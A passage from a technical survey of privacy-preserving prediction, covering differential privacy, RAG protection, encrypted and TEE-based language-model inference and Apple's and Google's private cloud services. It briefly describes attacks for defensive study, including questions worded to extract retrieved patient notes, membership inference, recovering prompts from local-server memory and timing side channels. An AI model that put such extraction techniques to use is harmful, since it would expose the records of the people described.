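The data requirement grows with the square of the VC dimension, whereas the requirement for DP training can be far larger or even infinite. However, the constants and logarithmic factors omitted from the table are enormous. For a VC dimension of 10, an error of 10%, a 4% chance of failure, ε just below 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula in the proof gives a requirement of more than 10²⁸ labelled records. A more careful analysis would probably reduce this number a great deal, but as it stands GenericBBL shows that everlasting prediction is possible without being practical for a hospital to use.

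There is also no known way to run the method efficiently for every class of classifiers. The difficulty is the relabelling step, which is efficient if the provider can list all the ways the class could label the records. With 10,000 patients, a cut-off on one blood reading allows only 10,001 labellings, but a class with a VC dimension of 10 could allow about 3 × 10³³, which is too many to list.

The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the queries come from the same population as the training records. That assumption is doubtful for an online service, whose users may be younger or healthier than hospital patients, and false if somebody submits invented records to corrupt the next training set. The privacy guarantee still holds in these cases, but the answers may become useless for everyone.

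*Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) adapts the construction so that only a fraction γ of the queries has to be genuine. The predictor may answer malicious queries wrongly, but it must still answer the genuine ones accurately. This requires a training set larger by a factor of about 1/(αγ), where α is the permitted error. If half the queries are genuine and the permitted error is 10%, the provider needs about 20 times as much data.

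Stemmer also addresses how to set δ when the system runs forever. The value of δ must stay far below one divided by the number of records, and here that number grows with every query. Lowering δ to match the expected number of queries would require more training data, so no fixed training set would last forever. Stemmer instead lets δ shrink over time, so that its sum over all queries stays small and the data requirement no longer depends on the number of queries.

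Some simple classifiers also have an efficient algorithm. One type calls a patient healthy if each of *d* measurements lies within its own normal range. For each measurement, Stemmer's algorithm keeps the healthy records closest to each end of the range. A query uses none of the privacy budget if it falls well inside or outside the range. If it falls among the stored records, it uses some, but it can also replace one of them, so the predictor gains a new record whenever it uses some of the budget on an old one. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to *d* rather than its square, and only slowly as the share of malicious queries rises. DP training is impossible for these classifiers if the measurements can be any real numbers.

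### Documents that a language model reads for someone else

A language model can reveal one person's record to another user even if it wasn't trained on either person's data. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the service searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. For example, a hospital could use RAG to let patients describe their symptoms and compare them with earlier patients' notes. Those earlier patients may never have used the model, and their notes may not be in its training set, but a cleverly worded question could still get the model to repeat what the notes contain.

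Removing names and other identifying words is the standard remedy, but it may also remove details that the answer needs. *DP-Fusion* lets a limited amount of the sensitive information through:

1. A tagging program marks the sensitive words in a document and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and places.
2. The language model reads the document with all the marked words blanked out and produces a probability for every possible next token. Call this distribution *p*.
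3. For each group *i*, the model reads the document again with only that group restored, which gives a distribution *q*ᵢ.
4. The system mixes the two as λᵢ*q*ᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)*p*. It makes λᵢ as large as it can while keeping the mixture within a set distance of *p*.
5. It averages the mixtures, draws the next token, and starts again from step 2.

The distance is the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily somebody could tell two distributions apart. Suppose the model gives a patient's surname a probability of 60% when the name is in its input and 0.01% when it isn't. With a distance limit of 0.01, λ is about 0.0017, and the mixture gives the surname a probability of about 0.11%. The averaging in step 5 then lowers it further.

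A Qwen model with seven billion parameters rewrote 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The attacker has the rest of the document and must pick the missing names, dates or code numbers from five candidates, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Lower perplexity on the original text is better.

| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.03 | 62.7% |
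| Sensitive words removed | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.426 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, best comparable setting | 8.44 | 28.7% |

DP-Fusion did much better than DP-Prompt, an earlier DP method, but performed about the same as removing the words. Unlike removal, it has a formal guarantee, but the stated ε ranges from 16 to 66, and even at 16 the formula would allow the attacker to be right almost every time. The evidence that the names are safe is therefore that these particular attacks failed.

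The gain was larger on 181 medical case reports, in which more than half of the text was sensitive. At a distance limit of 10, the rewritten reports were nearly as similar in meaning to the originals as unprotected rewrites (0.83 against 0.84, where 1 is identical). The attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 69% without protection. Removing the sensitive words reduced the similarity to 0.50.

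But a distance limit of 10 allows a privacy loss of 20 for every token, or 2,000 for a 100-token answer. The attacks also did worse than guessing, both here and when the words had been removed altogether, which suggests they were poor at extracting whatever information was left. A hospital would need tests with stronger attacks before it could rely on these results.

The protection also depends on accurate tagging. The experiments above used human labels. The best automatic tagger tested missed 3.9% of names and was less reliable for code numbers. With this tagger, attacks on the court cases succeeded 38% of the time against DP-Fusion at its strictest setting and 51% of the time against removal.

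*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses DP to pick keywords from the retrieved documents and gives the language model only these keywords and the question.

Neither method solves the problem of repeated questions, because privacy loss adds up each time the model uses a document. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget. A question uses up budget only for the documents that are relevant enough to it, and the system stops using a document when its budget runs out. If each use adds a privacy loss of ε = 1 and the budget is 10, a document can contribute to ten answers. In tests that included about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, the system answered a hundred or more questions with a total ε of about 10. Counting every question against every document could have required an ε of 1,000.

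Giving each document a privacy budget protects the people described in the documents, but it can expose the people who ask questions. Suppose a collection contains only a few documents about a rare disease, and several users' questions exhaust those documents' budgets. The next person who asks about the disease gets a noticeably worse answer and can infer that others asked before. The guarantee from Wu and colleagues treats the questions as given, so it doesn't limit what one user can learn about another user's questions.

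### What the operator still receives

In all of these designs, the operator receives the client's query in plain form. The classifiers in a private prediction service must take the record as input to vote on it, and DP-Fusion includes the user's question in every prompt, whether or not that prompt contains the document's sensitive words.

GenericBBL prolongs the exposure. An ordinary provider can delete a query as soon as it has answered, but an everlasting predictor like GenericBBL has to store its queries until the end of the round and then train on some of them. GenericBBL also trains its classifiers without DP, which is safe only while nobody outside the system sees them. An intruder who copied the system's memory would get both the stored queries and classifiers that may have memorised earlier ones.

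These methods therefore suit a client who trusts the operator but not its other users, such as a patient using their own hospital's service. A client who doesn't trust the operator needs the query to stay hidden while the classifiers process it. The noisy vote could, for example, be run inside an encrypted protocol.

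## Making predictions on encrypted records

A provider can compute a prediction from a client's record without being able to read the record. In *secure multi-party computation*, the client splits the record between several servers so that no single server can read it. In *homomorphic encryption*, the client encrypts the record in a form that a server can calculate with but not decrypt. Both methods can compute, for example, a risk score of 2 × age + 5 × number of symptoms, which is 155 for a 60-year-old patient with seven symptoms.

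### A score computed on shares

The patient's device splits each number into two *shares*, keeping only the last three digits of every result. To split an age of 60, it draws a random number from 0 to 999, say 813, and sends it to server A. It sends 247 to server B, because 813 + 247 = 1,060, which counts as 60.

| | Server A | Server B | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 813 | 247 | 60 |
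| Symptoms | 402 | 605 | 7 |
| 2 × age + 5 × symptoms | 636 | 519 | 155 |

Each server calculates the score from its own shares, and the device adds the two results.

Server A sees only random digits, and so does server B, because subtracting a random number from 60, or from any other age, gives every value from 0 to 999 with the same probability. Each server's view has exactly the same distribution for every record, which satisfies the query guarantee with ε_q = 0 and δ_q = 0. But the two servers can recover the age by adding their shares together, so the client has to trust them not to pool the shares.

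A neural network also has to multiply hidden numbers by each other. For this, the servers need shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, all prepared in advance. To multiply *x* and *y*, they reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* to each other, which look random, and use

$$xy=(x-a)(y-b)+(x-a)\,b+(y-b)\,a+ab .$$

Both servers know *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, so each can calculate its share of the right-hand side. This takes one exchange of messages. Steps such as exponentials take several exchanges, and this traffic accounts for most of the running time, according to an audit of 62 systems that run language models and similar networks on hidden data (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*).

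### The same score under encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. Here is a toy version of CKKS, the scheme behind most recent systems of this kind. The device has a secret key *s* = 37 and keeps the last five digits of every result. To encrypt a number *m*, it picks a random *a* and a small error *e* and sends the pair (*a*, *b*), where

$$b = 100m+e-a\,s .$$

With *a* = 4,321 and *e* = 2, the age becomes (4,321, 46,125). With *a* = 2,222 and *e* = −1, the symptom count becomes (2,222, 18,485). The server multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 5, adds them and returns (19,752, 84,675). The device calculates 19,752 × 37 + 84,675, keeps the last five digits, 15,499, and divides by 100 to get 154.99, which rounds to 155.

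A key of 37 is easy to guess, so real systems replace these single numbers with polynomials that have tens of thousands of coefficients, chosen so that the best known attacks would take around 2¹²⁸ steps. The query guarantee then holds against any provider with realistic computing power but, unlike the guarantee with shares, not against one with unlimited computing power.

The errors grow as the server calculates, and each multiplication of two encrypted numbers uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the server must restore it with a slow operation called *bootstrapping*. CKKS can also only add and multiply, so the server must approximate exponentials and divisions by polynomials or repeated multiplication. Multiplying large matrices takes most of a language model's running time in ordinary use, but because of these limits, the small steps in between often take longer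 under encryption.

*EncryptedLLM*, a 2025 benchmark of GPT-2 under encryption, explains that only the client can read the result because only the client has the key. The provider may still learn the length of the query and the number of tokens in the answer. Most designs also assume that the provider follows the protocol. Das and colleagues found this assumption in 55 of the 62 systems, and only four protected against a provider that cheats. Without that protection, a dishonest provider could run a different model and return a wrong diagnosis without the client noticing.

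### What an encrypted answer costs

CryptoNets (Gilad-Bachrach et al., 2016) was an early demonstration that a neural network can classify encrypted data. Language models are much larger and repeat the whole calculation for every token they generate.

BumbleBee, a common point of comparison, combines homomorphic encryption with secure two-party computation. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts its speed at about eight minutes per token on LLaMA-7B. The audit by Das and colleagues gives 832 seconds (nearly 14 minutes) and 5.6 gigabytes of traffic per token.

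Several systems from 2026 use homomorphic encryption alone, which removes most of the traffic:

- **Cachemir**, by Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, keeps an encrypted KV cache, which earlier systems of this kind could not use efficiently. For 1,024 tokens, the cache takes up about 17 gigabytes.
- **ROSETTA**, by Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, switches to a second encryption scheme for steps that involve only a few numbers, such as a division. The second scheme looks up results in a table. In one test, this cut the time for a common step called softmax from 44 to 22 seconds.
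- Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, encrypt only the end of the prompt. The server processes the rest in the ordinary way.

The table compares these with BumbleBee and three other systems from the audit. PUMA splits the data among three servers, SIGMA uses two servers and a dealer that prepares random numbers for them, and NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption.

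| System | Parameters | Hardware | Time per token | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | 7 billion | Ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB of traffic |
| PUMA | 7 billion | Three servers on a fast local network | 164 s | 2.1 GB of traffic |
| SIGMA | 7–13 billion | Graphics processors (GPUs) | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB of traffic, plus 255–419 GB of prepared keys |
| NEXUS | 8 billion | Four A100 GPUs | 52 s | Average over a batch of 32 queries, about 28 minutes for one |
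| Cachemir | 8 billion | One A100 GPU | 97 s or 490 s | Two papers disagree |
| ROSETTA | 8 billion | One A100 GPU | 311 s | 512 tokens of text so far |
| Park and colleagues | 7 billion | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | 33 s | Only the last 128 of 4,096 input tokens encrypted |

ROSETTA's improvement over BumbleBee depends on GPUs. On an ordinary processor, ROSETTA takes 2.3 hours per token, about ten times as long as the audit's figure for BumbleBee. Its advantage on such a processor is that the client sends one encrypted query and waits, whereas with BumbleBee the client must exchange gigabytes of data with the server throughout the computation.

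Cachemir's speed is uncertain. The Cachemir paper reports 1.61 minutes per token, but the ROSETTA paper, which shares three authors with it, reports 8.16 minutes for its own version of Cachemir on the same type of GPU. Both papers report about 4.25 hours on an ordinary processor, so the difference seems to come from the GPU timings. Both teams also estimated their totals by adding up timings of separate parts.

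Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran all 32 layers of a Llama-3 model in sequence. Processing a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens took 366 seconds on one H100 GPU, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older way of arranging the data. The client converts the text into embeddings before encrypting it, and the design treats the model's weights as public. Replacing the model's functions with polynomials raised its perplexity only from 12.67 to 12.79, but Fan and colleagues measured this without encryption.

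The fastest figures come from conference slides, also titled *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, by the team that encrypts only the end of the prompt. With eight newer RTX 5090 GPUs, they report 15 seconds to the first token and one second per token after that. Newer GPUs alone would not make generation 33 times faster than in their January paper, and the team does not explain the rest of the gain in the slides. If these figures are accurate, a 200-token answer would take about three and a half minutes, compared with nearly two hours at the January speed and 17 hours with ROSETTA.

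With this approach, the client decides what to encrypt. A patient could write general medical background in plain text at the start of the prompt and encrypt their own symptoms at the end. The provider can read everything before the encrypted part, so a patient who names a disease in the background reveals it.

A classifier needs only one pass to produce an answer, but even that is slow for a language model running on encrypted data. For BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input on a GPU and 9.6 minutes on an ordinary processor, averaged over 256 inputs. If the whole batch finishes together, every answer takes about ten hours on the GPU. This may suit a laboratory that processes samples overnight, but not a patient waiting for a diagnosis.

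Das and colleagues warn against ranking such systems by their published speeds. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems, only one was directly comparable, because one team had deliberately rebuilt the other's system. They found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they project between two minutes and four hours per token. The interactive systems would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit connection however fast the servers are.

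Lin and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, conclude that cryptography is impractical for commercial services and propose disguising the query instead. In their system, AloePri, the client secretly reassigns the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so that each stands for another, and alters the weights to match. The server then runs the altered model at normal speed. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, and the attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. The client needs a copy of the weights, so providers that keep their models secret can't use AloePri. Its guarantee, which is based on noise in the weights, is also weaker than that of encryption, so a better attack could recover more.

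### Why a hidden query does not make the answer private

Encryption determines who can read the data during a calculation, while DP limits what the result reveals about the data used to produce it, so a service can have either without the other.

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a patient's record was used to train the hospitals' classifier. The insurer encrypts the record, submits it and decrypts the ten probabilities. Apart from tiny errors, they match those an unencrypted service would return, so membership inference works just as well. If the hospitals trained without DP, encryption does not protect their patients from someone who can submit queries. It may even help the attacker, because the provider can count encrypted queries but cannot see that hundreds of them are variations on one person's record.

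The new client has a similar problem after decrypting the answer. Encryption hides a diagnosis of heart disease from the provider, but an insurer can read it if the client forwards the result.

The simplest way to protect both the new client and the hospitals' patients is to train one model with DP and run it under encryption. This requires the hospitals to train a model together. If they can't, each can keep its own model and contribute only a vote.

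### How CaPC combines encryption with a noisy vote

*CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud et al., 2021) presents a protocol for hospitals that want a second opinion from one another. The protocol uses cryptography for *confidentiality*, so that only a hospital itself can read its data, and DP for *privacy*, so that other hospitals cannot infer its data from its predictions.

One hospital has a patient whose diagnosis is unclear. The other hospitals have each trained a model on their own patients. A separate organisation, the *privacy guardian*, adds the noise.

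1. **Query.** The querying hospital encrypts the patient's record and sends it to the others. Each answering hospital runs its model on the encrypted record and gets encrypted scores for the possible diagnoses.
2. **Mask.** Each answering hospital subtracts random numbers from its scores while they are still encrypted and returns the result. The querying hospital decrypts it but sees only masked scores.
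3. **Vote.** The two hospitals use a *garbled circuit*, a method that lets two parties calculate something from their combined inputs without showing them to each other. It finds the diagnosis with the highest score and turns it into a vote, split into one share for each hospital.
4. **Add noise.** The answering hospitals send their shares to the guardian, which adds them up and adds noise to each total. The querying hospital adds up its own shares.
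5. **Reveal.** The guardian and the querying hospital use another garbled circuit to combine their totals and find the diagnosis with the most votes after noise. Only the querying hospital receives the answer.

Suppose three hospitals answer, and two of them vote for heart disease. The querying hospital might hold the shares 37, 85 and 22, and the guardian 64, 16 and 78. If every sum keeps only its last two digits, their totals are 44 and 58, which add up to 02, or two votes. Neither the hospital nor the guardian can work out the count from its own total alone. With only three voters, though, the noise needed to hide one vote could easily change the winner.

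| Information | Hidden from | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The new patient's record | Answering hospitals and the guardian | Encryption |
| Each answering hospital's model and vote | The querying hospital and the guardian | Encryption and shares |
| Records used to train the answering models | The querying hospital, which sees the final answer | Noise in the vote |

The new patient still has to trust their own hospital, which reads both the record and the answer. A patient with suitable software could in principle avoid this by acting as the querying party.

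All parties must follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. The guardian must not cooperate with any hospital. If it shared what it receives with the querying hospital, the two could add their shares and read every hospital's vote without noise. Even then, the guardian could not see the new patient's record unless the querying hospital handed it over. If several answering hospitals cooperate with an attacker, the record remains confidential, but the privacy loss ε grows in proportion to their number.

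### What CaPC achieved in tests

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested CaPC on images, not patient records. They divided CIFAR-10 among 50 parties and a set of house-number images among 250. In each test, three parties submitted about 550 queries each and retrained their own models on the answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 20, and by 1.9 points on house numbers at ε = 2. The gain on house numbers was 2.6 points when the parties used three different model designs. Federated learning normally requires all parties to use the same design.

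The guarantee at ε = 20 is far too loose to be reassuring, and CaPC needs many participants to do better. In another test, the researchers kept the total number of house-number pictures fixed and changed the number of parties:

| Parties | Gain in accuracy (points) | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.62 | 3.50 |
| 200 | 1.45 | 3.32 |
| 250 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 300 | 3.07 | 2.40 |
| 400 | 3.87 | 1.91 |

A vote among more parties can tolerate more noise without changing the winner. But part of the gain comes from each party having fewer pictures to train on, so its own model starts out worse and has more to learn from the others. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that a small group of hospitals could imitate a large one if each hospital split its records into several groups and trained a model on each group.

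CaPC helped most when some kinds of picture were scarce. When the researchers removed 80% of the horses, ships and trucks from the CIFAR-10 training data, CaPC raised the average accuracy across classes by up to 9.9 points. A hospital that rarely sees a disease might similarly benefit from asking hospitals that see it often.

Running a model on an encrypted picture took 100 to 1,000 times as long as on an unencrypted one, depending on the level of security. The other steps added little time. A small model that normally takes ten milliseconds would take one to ten seconds, which is acceptable for a second opinion. But each party that answers a question must run its own encrypted prediction, so sending one question to 249 others requires 249 predictions. The software also revealed some details of the models' design, such as which type of artificial neuron they used.

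After receiving an answer, the querying hospital adds the new patient's record to its own training data. When it later votes on another hospital's patient, the guardian's noise protects this record too. Sharing the retrained model in any other way requires a separate DP guarantee.

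## Running the model on the client's device or in protected hardware

If the hospitals trained their classifier with DP, they can give everyone a copy, and each new client can run it on their own device. The training noise protects the hospitals' patients from anyone who studies the weights. The new client sends nothing, so the provider's view *V*(*x*) is empty whatever the record contains, and the query guarantee holds with ε_q = 0 and δ_q = 0. Running the model locally doesn't reduce its accuracy.

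Training with differential privacy matters more when the model runs on the client's device than when it runs as an online service, because anyone who downloads the model can inspect its weights and run it on as many records as they like.

### What running a model at home requires

The model has to fit on the device. A classifier that reads a dozen fields fits on any phone, but language models are harder to fit. Four open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters take up 2.8 to 9.1 gigabytes even when compressed, and the strongest models are far larger. A client who also wants a language model trained with DP throughout has fewer options, such as VaultGemma, which has only one billion parameters.

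The owner also has to be willing to release the weights, and the companies behind the strongest models usually keep theirs secret. Hospitals may have reason to hesitate too, because the attack that Jayaraman and Evans used to infer ethnicity needed a model's weights, and DP training did not stop it.

Finally, the model's answer has to stay on the device, because the provider will see it if the app uploads it as usage data. Even downloading the model can reveal something about the client if the model has a narrow purpose, such as estimating the risk of HIV.

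### Copies that local software leaves behind

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, three popular programs for running language models on one's own computer. They put a random code into every prompt so they could trace any copy they found later.

After each answer, 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt remained in llama.cpp's memory. The software copies a prompt several times while preparing it for the model and does not overwrite the memory it releases. After 12 users had taken turns on one running server, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of them. A patch that erased some of the copies reduced the total from 110 to 78, but the researchers could still recover prompts from 11 users. Running part of the model on a GPU did not solve the problem either. After the server shut down, the researchers found no copies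 in the memory they examined.

By default, the tested version of LM Studio also wrote prompts to an unencrypted log, where they remained days later. Changing one setting stopped this. Ollama left no such copies in the files the researchers searched, and neither program sent prompts over the internet during the tests.

Two further failures affect people who share a server, such as the staff of a clinic:

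- **Saved conversations.** If the operator of a llama.cpp server lets users save conversations, one user can load another's. This worked in all 200 attempts, although each user had their own valid key. When the researchers then asked the model to continue the conversation, it repeated the other user's secret code 126 times.
- **Response times.** The server answers faster if it has recently processed a prompt with the same beginning. With one model, the first word appeared after 0.3 seconds instead of 3. A user can therefore guess the beginning of someone else's prompt and find out from the delay whether the guess was right. The two cases were perfectly distinguishable, even over an ordinary internet connection.

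For a patient who is the only user of a laptop, the main risk is the leftover copies. To read them, an attacker needs a program running under the patient's account. Such a program might be able to record new prompts anyway, but the copies also expose old ones. The failures on shared servers matter more if strangers can connect. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers reachable from the public internet, though they did not try to attack them.

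### How protected hardware works

A client whose device is too small to run the model can send the query to a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of a computer. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read the TEE's memory, and neither can the machine's administrators. The hardware encrypts this memory to defend against physical attacks. Some TEEs protect an entire virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*.

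The client needs evidence that the provider is really using a TEE and has not changed the program inside. *Remote attestation* supplies it:

1. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to the hardware.
3. The client's device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects.
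4. If both are correct, the device encrypts the query so that only the protected program can read it.

The provider then sees only encrypted messages, their length and their timing. But attestation only identifies the program, so the hash will still be correct if the approved program logs every query. The client must therefore trust whoever inspected the code, as well as the hardware manufacturer's design and its handling of the keys.

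If any part of a trusted execution environment's (TEE's) protection fails, the provider may be able to read the client's entire record. Local DP noise that the client adds before sending the record still protects it if an attacker takes over the server, but the noise makes the answer less accurate, which a TEE does not.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, calls the design "exceptional". It also explains that Apple did not use homomorphic encryption because the technique could not yet handle models of this size. The servers therefore need the request unencrypted.

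Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the path of a request:

1. The device asks for a list of available servers. The system that supplies the list knows which model the device needs but not who is asking.
2. The device checks each server's certificate and makes sure that its software appears in a public log. It then encrypts the request for those servers only.
3. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
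4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to inspect a running server, including remote logins and general-purpose logs. Each server also encrypts its disk with a new random key at every restart, which makes older data unreadable. An attacker who took over one server could read only a small share of requests and could not direct a chosen person's requests to it.

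Outside researchers can download the software and compare it with the log, and Apple cannot remove a log entry unnoticed. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so a harmful version could handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple examined it. The evidence would still remain in the log.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same requirements but adds safeguards for hardware that Apple does not make.

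Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware involved. Apple can add entries, but cryptographic checks would expose any change to old ones. For components that could leak user data if tampered with, the attestation relies on security chips from at least two independent companies, so a flaw in one company's chip is not enough to fake it. Apple alone approves the software. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview period, so the earliest users had less protection than the full design provides.

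### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service for its Gemini models in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), requests also pass through relays run by other companies, and an anonymous token replaces the user's identity. The device sets up an encrypted connection to a server in an AMD TEE. That server passes the request on to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Each machine checks the next before sending it any data. Google discards the data when the user's session ends and sees only anonymous statistics, such as totals with DP noise.

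The TPUs do not run in a standard TEE. Google describes them as a hardened platform with "comparable" properties, including memory that outsiders cannot read and no way for administrators to log in.

At launch, outsiders could verify less than they can with Apple's service. Google published hashes of the server programs, but a hash shows only whether a program has changed, not what it does. The client's device checked that the server held a secret key rather than examining the full attestation itself. Google issues that key only to machines that pass its internal tests, so a client had to trust Google to run those tests honestly. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

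Google also hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says the firm reviewed the overall architecture and then examined selected components more closely. In the full report, NCC Group (2025) says its coverage of several components was limited and warns that an attacker might identify users from the timing of messages through the relay. Such an attack would reveal who sent a request but not its contents. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the attack works only under certain conditions and that Google considers the risk low.

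| | Apple, own data centres | Apple, Google's data centres | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs, Google security chip | AMD processors, Google TPUs |
| When user data are deleted | After the answer | After the answer | At the end of the session |
| What outsiders can inspect | Server software and a public log | The same, once fully in place | Hashes of the software and a summary of the audit |

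### Speed and known weaknesses

Running a model in protected hardware is far faster than computing on encrypted data. Lin and colleagues cite a system for GPUs with built-in protection that loses less than 20% of its throughput on models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. But many data centres still use older GPUs without this feature, and their operators would have to run the model on a protected CPU.

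*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model with three billion parameters took 14 times as long to run in an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE) as on an unprotected GPU. Almost all of the delay came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since the same CPU without protection took 13 times as long as the GPU.

The main weakness of TEEs is *side channels*, which are signs of what a program is doing that are visible from outside, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. If a program takes longer to process one diagnosis than another, someone who times it can tell them apart without decrypting anything. *SNPeek*, by Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, analyses side channels in privacy software on real confidential virtual machines. Possible attackers include the provider and other customers with virtual machines on the same computer.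 Apple says it does not rely on the protected hardware alone to stop such attacks in Google's data centres.

Data can also leak when a TEE sends work to a faster chip. In some designs, the TEE disguises numbers with random *masks*, sends them to an ordinary GPU for calculation and then removes the effect of the masks from the results. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this is unsafe if the TEE saves time by building all its masks from a small fixed set. Someone who controls the GPU can then work out secrets that protect the model's weights, or tamper with the calculation undetected. The attacks targeted companies' models rather than users' prompts, but any design that hides prompts with masks also needs fresh masks.

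### How SpliTEE combines a TEE with DP noise

SpliTEE uses masks to hide prompts from the provider, and it uses each mask only once. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x*, which depends on the prompt, by a table of weights *W*. An Intel TEE and an ordinary GPU divide this work:

1. Before any prompt arrives, the TEE draws random noise *η* and calculates *Wη*.
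2. When it needs *Wx*, it sends the GPU *x* + *η*.
3. The GPU returns *W*(*x* + *η*), which equals *Wx* + *Wη*.
4. The TEE subtracts *Wη*, which leaves *Wx*.

If *x* is 3, *W* is 2 and *η* is 50, the GPU receives 53 and returns 106. The TEE subtracts *Wη*, which is 100, and gets *Wx*, which is 6. This works only for multiplication by fixed weights and similar linear steps, so the TEE does all other steps itself.

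The accuracy limits for local DP do not apply because the TEE has the clean record and removes the noise. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection*, tested a design that leaves the noise in. A TEE on the client's side replaces some words with similar ones before the text goes to the server. At a stated ε of 1, accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.5% to 82.7%. With larger models, the protection added 29% to 38% to the running time.

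### How much noise SpliTEE adds

Batan Arachchige and colleagues set the noise according to how much *x* can change when one token of the prompt changes. The model rescales *x* before most of these multiplications, which limits its length. If *x* has *d* numbers and the model multiplies them by fixed weights **α** after rescaling, the change is at most

$$\Delta=2\sqrt d\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_4,\qquad \lVert\alpha\rVert_4=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^4\Big)^{1/4}.$$

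The noise on each number has a standard deviation of Δ/μ. Here μ, which the researchers write as ε, is the same measure of distance between two bell curves that Mitchell and colleagues used in their audit. The model with three billion parameters has *d* = 3,072. If every weight in **α** were 1, Δ would be about 825, so at μ = 1 the noise would be hundreds of times as large as the numbers it hides.

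This is more noise than the guarantee requires. Replacing ‖**α**‖₄ with the largest weight in **α** gives a limit that is also valid and never higher. In the example, this lowers the limit from 825 to 111.

Large noise causes a practical problem, because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps seven digits stores 5,000 + 1.234567 as 5,001.235. When it subtracts the 5,000, it gets 1.235. Such errors can make the model choose a different word, after which the rest of the answer may differ too. The researchers compared 100 answers with those of the unprotected model:

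| μ per token | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| About 0.08 | 10% | 42.6% | 95.6% |
| Slalom, an earlier design | 0% | 20.2% | 93.1% |

Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019, uses masks that hide the numbers perfectly, much like the random shares in secure multi-party computation. These masks require rounding the model's numbers to whole numbers, which changes the answers more.

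On average, SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU, while the TEE alone took 14 times as long. With a four-billion-parameter model, an 800-token answer took up to 36 seconds with SpliTEE, compared with 83 for the TEE alone. A provider with newer, protected GPUs would do much better without SpliTEE. The TEE also needs to store the masks, and every prompt uses some up.

### Whether the noise hides the prompt

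The formal guarantee is weak. The stated μ covers one token in one exchange with the GPU, but the TEE sends at least 85 masked lists per token as it works through the model's 28 layers. Under the composition rule for this kind of noise, a 100-token prompt at μ = 1 has a total μ of about √(100 × 85), or 92, before the model generates any output. The formula would then allow an ideal attacker to tell two prompts apart practically every time. Lowering μ to 0.1 reduces the total to about 9, but such an attacker would still be wrong only about twice in a million attempts. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that they do not add up these losses, because a guarantee for the total would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

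They rely instead on their own attack. They trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the data visible to the GPU in the first layer, and tested it on 500 new prompts.
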